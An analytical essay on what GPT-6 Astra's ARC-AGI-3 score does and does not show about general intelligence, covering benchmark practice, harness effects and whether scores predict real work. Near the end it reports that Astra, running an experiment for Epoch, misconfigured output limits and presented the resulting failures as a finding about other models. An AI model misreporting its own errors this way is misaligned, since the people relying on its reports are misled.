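After GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, OpenAI declared that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun. Nobody disputed the score, but ARC Prize, which built and ran the test, disagreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

A high score might support any of three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

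| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system can solve this family of puzzles | A high score on enough hidden puzzles by the same makers, with no leaked answers |
| It can adapt to new rules in areas its training covers | A high score on puzzles whose rules were absent from its training |
| It learns new skills as efficiently as people | Human-level results on many unrelated skills, counting the earlier experience of both people and AI |

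The leading systems can clearly solve ARC-AGI's puzzles. For this claim, it makes no difference how many look-alikes they practised on.

There is also good evidence that they can adapt to some new rules. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning at least some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, provided that the model's training covers the field well and the task shows whether an attempt worked. The games in ARC-AGI-3 meet the second condition, because a level ends only when the player wins. Astra's score on them is better evidence of adaptation than a high score on grid puzzles, since few of the mechanics in the hidden games appear in the public ones. But outsiders can't confirm that those mechanics were absent from Astra's training.

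In Beger and Mitchell's ConceptARC study, o3's score falls from 75.6% to about 55% if a correct grid counts only when the stated rule is the intended one. The human score falls from 73% to 54%, or to about 67% if the people whose rules were unclear understood the puzzles as well as the others did. ARC-AGI's official scores don't include stated rules, so nobody can make the same correction for the leading models of 2026.

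The claim that a system learns as efficiently as people is much bigger. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 55 hidden games from one studio are a small sample of human skills. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) suspected that the model would do best in fields where its answers are easy to verify, which is close to Chollet's condition about feedback. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and no single score could show that.

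### How much should a high score change our minds?

How much a high score shows depends on how likely a system is to get it without being a good learner. In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 are good learners and 100 only know the style of the puzzles. If 90% of the good learners and 80% of the others reach a certain score, then 170 models reach it, and 90 of them, or 53%, are good learners. Any given model had a 50% chance of being a good learner before the test, so a high score barely changes that estimate.

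Now suppose the puzzles use unfamiliar mechanics, and only 10% of the models that know the style reach the score. Of the 100 models that succeed, 90 are good learners, so the chance rises to 90%. The table adds two more cases and shows what a low score would mean. All the percentages are invented.

| Test | Good learners that reach the score | Style-only models that reach it | Chance of a good learner after a high score | After a low score |
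|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rules | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Unfamiliar mechanics | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar mechanics, but developers trained on similar games | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar mechanics, with a harness that loses the model's plans | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

How much a score shows also depends on how common good learners are. If only one model in five is a good learner, a high score on unfamiliar mechanics raises the chance that a model is one from 20% to 69%, while a high score on familiar rules raises it to just 22%.

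More tests in the same style would add little, because a model that has learned the style can use it on all of them, so the results wouldn't be independent. Ten independent results like the one on familiar rules would together raise the chance from 50% to 76%, but ten related results would raise it less.

Real models don't divide neatly into two groups, since a good learner may also know the author's style. Nobody knows the real percentage for models that only know the style.

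### Is learning a style simply learning?

Some people see nothing wrong with training for a benchmark. As one of o3's defenders pointed out, ARC-AGI's public training set exists for training. People also improve with practice, and someone who wants a job done usually cares little how the worker learned to do it.

This is a good argument when the task itself is useful. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Even if Anthropic had trained the model on a million charts, its charts would still be useful to Epoch's staff.

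Filling in coloured grids has little practical use, so an ARC-AGI score is interesting because of what it might indicate about performance on other tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* objects to specialised preparation because it can raise scores without improving performance in any other domain, which makes the scores less informative.

A *Fast Company* article, quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, includes the harsher description "preemptive brute forcing", or trying to guess every possible task in advance. Chollet said in the article that he expected the same with ARC-AGI-3, though it would be harder and more expensive. "Brute forcing" seems too dismissive, because NVARC failed most of the hidden tasks despite all its look-alikes. A model therefore has to recognise rules in new settings and combine them, as well as store examples.

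People also bring experience to the test. ARC Prize's ideal test-taker has never heard of ARC-AGI-3, but an adult has spent decades handling objects and has probably played video games. Even if no game in the test resembles an existing one, a gamer knows that levels get harder and that trying every key is worthwhile. Chollet and colleagues write that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the way AI reasoning is. The experiments with Raven's test count against a strong version of this claim, because a short lesson on the rules raised children's scores. Still, people seem to need far less practice than AI systems.

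It is fairer to distinguish between broad and narrow experience. Gamers did not develop their habits to pass ARC-AGI-3, and those habits might also help them use an unfamiliar phone or ticket machine. To check whether a model's practice is equally broad, researchers could train one copy of a model on games that resemble the test's and another on an equal amount of other material, then have both learn to use unfamiliar software. If the copy trained on games learned the software faster, its training taught it something general. If it improved only at games, its higher ARC-AGI-3 score would be a misleading sign of progress. The result could settle much of the dispute, because both sides value general improvement.

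### Learning before a test and learning during it

ARC Prize measures learning in ARC-AGI-3 by counting actions. It acknowledges in its paper that a learner can also save time and computing power or reduce risk, but it uses the action count to stand for all of these. The count leaves out reasoning, tool use and retries inside the model that don't change the game, as well as everything the model learned in training.

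The count therefore shows how much new experience a system needed in a game, given everything it already knew. A model trained on a million similar games and a model trained on none get the same score if they make the same number of moves. The count is enough for someone who only needs to know how quickly a model will cope in similar situations. But Chollet's formula also includes experience from before the test, and if the developer doesn't disclose the training, nobody else can work out which model learned more efficiently.

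Astra usually needed fewer moves than people but cost about 27 times as much per game, so the result depends on how efficiency is measured. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before a $5 bonus for each one they completed. Prices for AI models tend to fall quickly, so the gap may not last.

Some records do show learning during play. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze. As it played, it added programs for fighting, for predicting the patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. Astra was learning how this particular game worked, but guards and patrols are common in video games, so it may have known what to look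 for.

A more direct way to measure learning during a test is to have the model play the same game repeatedly. Epoch AI does this with the board game Earthborne Rangers. A model plays eight times to learn and then twice for a score, and Epoch reports the better of the two scores. When Epoch launched the test, it titled its analysis "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice". Since GPT-6 Astra was released, the leading models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best human players.

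The higher scores don't by themselves show that models now learn from practice. Suppose one model scores 40 in its first game and 70 in its last, while another scores 70 in both. Only the first has shown that it can learn during the test. The second may have started with better general strategy, or its training data may have included information about the game. Reporting the better of two games also makes each model look slightly stronger than it is. Epoch's design is still valuable because it lets researchers compare early games with late ones. ARC-AGI-3 never repeats a game in this way, although its later levels build on earlier ones.

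### What a low score can mean

A low score shows that a model failed under particular conditions, and poor reasoning is only one possible cause. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. Someone who saw only the 17.5% might have concluded that the model couldn't figure out how the games worked.

In the last row of the table of invented percentages, the harness stops most good learners from succeeding, so a low score reduces the chance that a model is a good learner only from 50% to 46%. A high score is still informative, because a model is unlikely to do well under these conditions just by knowing the style.

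But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the standard harness, by deciding for itself what to write down. A low score, whatever its cause, also matters to anyone who plans to use the model in a similar set-up.

Researchers can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time. If a model fails with images, they can give it the same puzzle as text, as Beger and colleagues did with o3. A score can also understate how well a model reasons. In the same study, o3 with tools stated the intended rule for more image puzzles than it solved.

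ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula can also hide success, because a model that wins every level slowly still gets a low score. The model's replay would show that it had worked out how to win.

Changing the harness can also rule out some explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on a variant of tr87 with the Duke harness, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper took this as clear evidence that neither reading the screen nor the format of the interface was limiting models. That seems right for tr87, but it is too broad a claim about the whole benchmark, because Astra's results later showed that how an interface handles memory can make an enormous difference.

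A low score is more convincing if the same model does well on an easier test in the same format. The o3 preview did well on ARC-AGI-1 and very badly on ARC-AGI-2. Most of that drop can't be due to difficulty reading grids or writing out answers, and is probably due to harder rules. The cause of Inkling 2 Small's drop from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 is less clear, because ARC-AGI-3's games also require the model to remember a long series of moves.

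### Do the scores predict anything else?

Chollet warned in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance elsewhere. No published study seems to have correlated ARC-AGI with other benchmarks across many models since then. Some studies include a test called ARC, but this is usually the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, an unrelated set of school science questions.

Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval,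 a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. Some correlations in that study rest on as few as five models, so this one may not be reliable.

ARC-AGI would probably correlate with other benchmarks even if its scores came largely from practice. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, and their developers may have trained them on more puzzles. A useful study would have to show that ARC-AGI provides information that other tests don't.

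*One Capability or Many?* (2026) combines many benchmarks into a general index for 421 model configurations and tests how well the index predicts results on economic tasks, leaving the predicted task out of the calculation. Researchers could apply this method to ARC-AGI by comparing models with equal index scores. If those with higher ARC-AGI scores also learned unfamiliar software faster, for example, the puzzles would help predict something the index alone does not.

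The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra offers a rough comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index in the table combines results from many benchmarks. Its scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the computer-use scores come from OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
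| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |

Epoch AI set the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Astra's four-point gain is a fifth of the difference between those two models. This is a solid improvement for less than two months, but much smaller than the eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on similar games could explain the contrast. It could also be that a model makes little progress in the games until it can keep track of a long plan, and then succeeds in most of them.

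ARC Prize's best argument for its benchmarks' predictive value is o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, that result revealed a new ability to reason that no other benchmark identified so precisely at the time. Coding agents that rely on such reasoning became widely useful over the following year. This is a success for the benchmark, but it is one case described in hindsight, and OpenAI had trained o3 on public ARC tasks.

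Even a test made of real work tasks may poorly predict performance on other work. GDPval is a public OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, tested five models on an extended version with held-out tasks.

| Model | Public benchmark | Mercor's extended version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
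| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Fable 5 came last on the public benchmark and first on the extended one. Harder tasks could explain why every model lost points, but they less easily explain why Fable 5 lost about half as many as most of the others. The other four models may have been better prepared for the public tasks, or the new tasks may happen to suit Fable 5. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are not enough.

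Epoch tested six models on its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, slightly ahead of Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness, as it did in Epoch's tests. With only two models, one of the harnesses could easily match Epoch's order by chance. Still, a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work to the required standard.

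The 65% is also worse than it sounds. It is the share of Epoch's grading criteria that the model's work met, and when Hong and colleagues reported the same average for their October tests, they explained that Epoch would have rejected or revised every task. In one of those tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as an important finding about the models instead of recognising its own mistake. A player with a wrong idea in an ARC-AGI-3 game usually can't finish the level, but Astra's experiment gave no comparable sign that it had failed.

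Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that required judgment. ARC-AGI's puzzles are closer to the clearly defined kind, because each has a right answer or a definite way to win. But Epoch's results come from one organisation. It has also removed at least one task that a model could already do, so the averages make AI look somewhat less useful to Epoch than it is.
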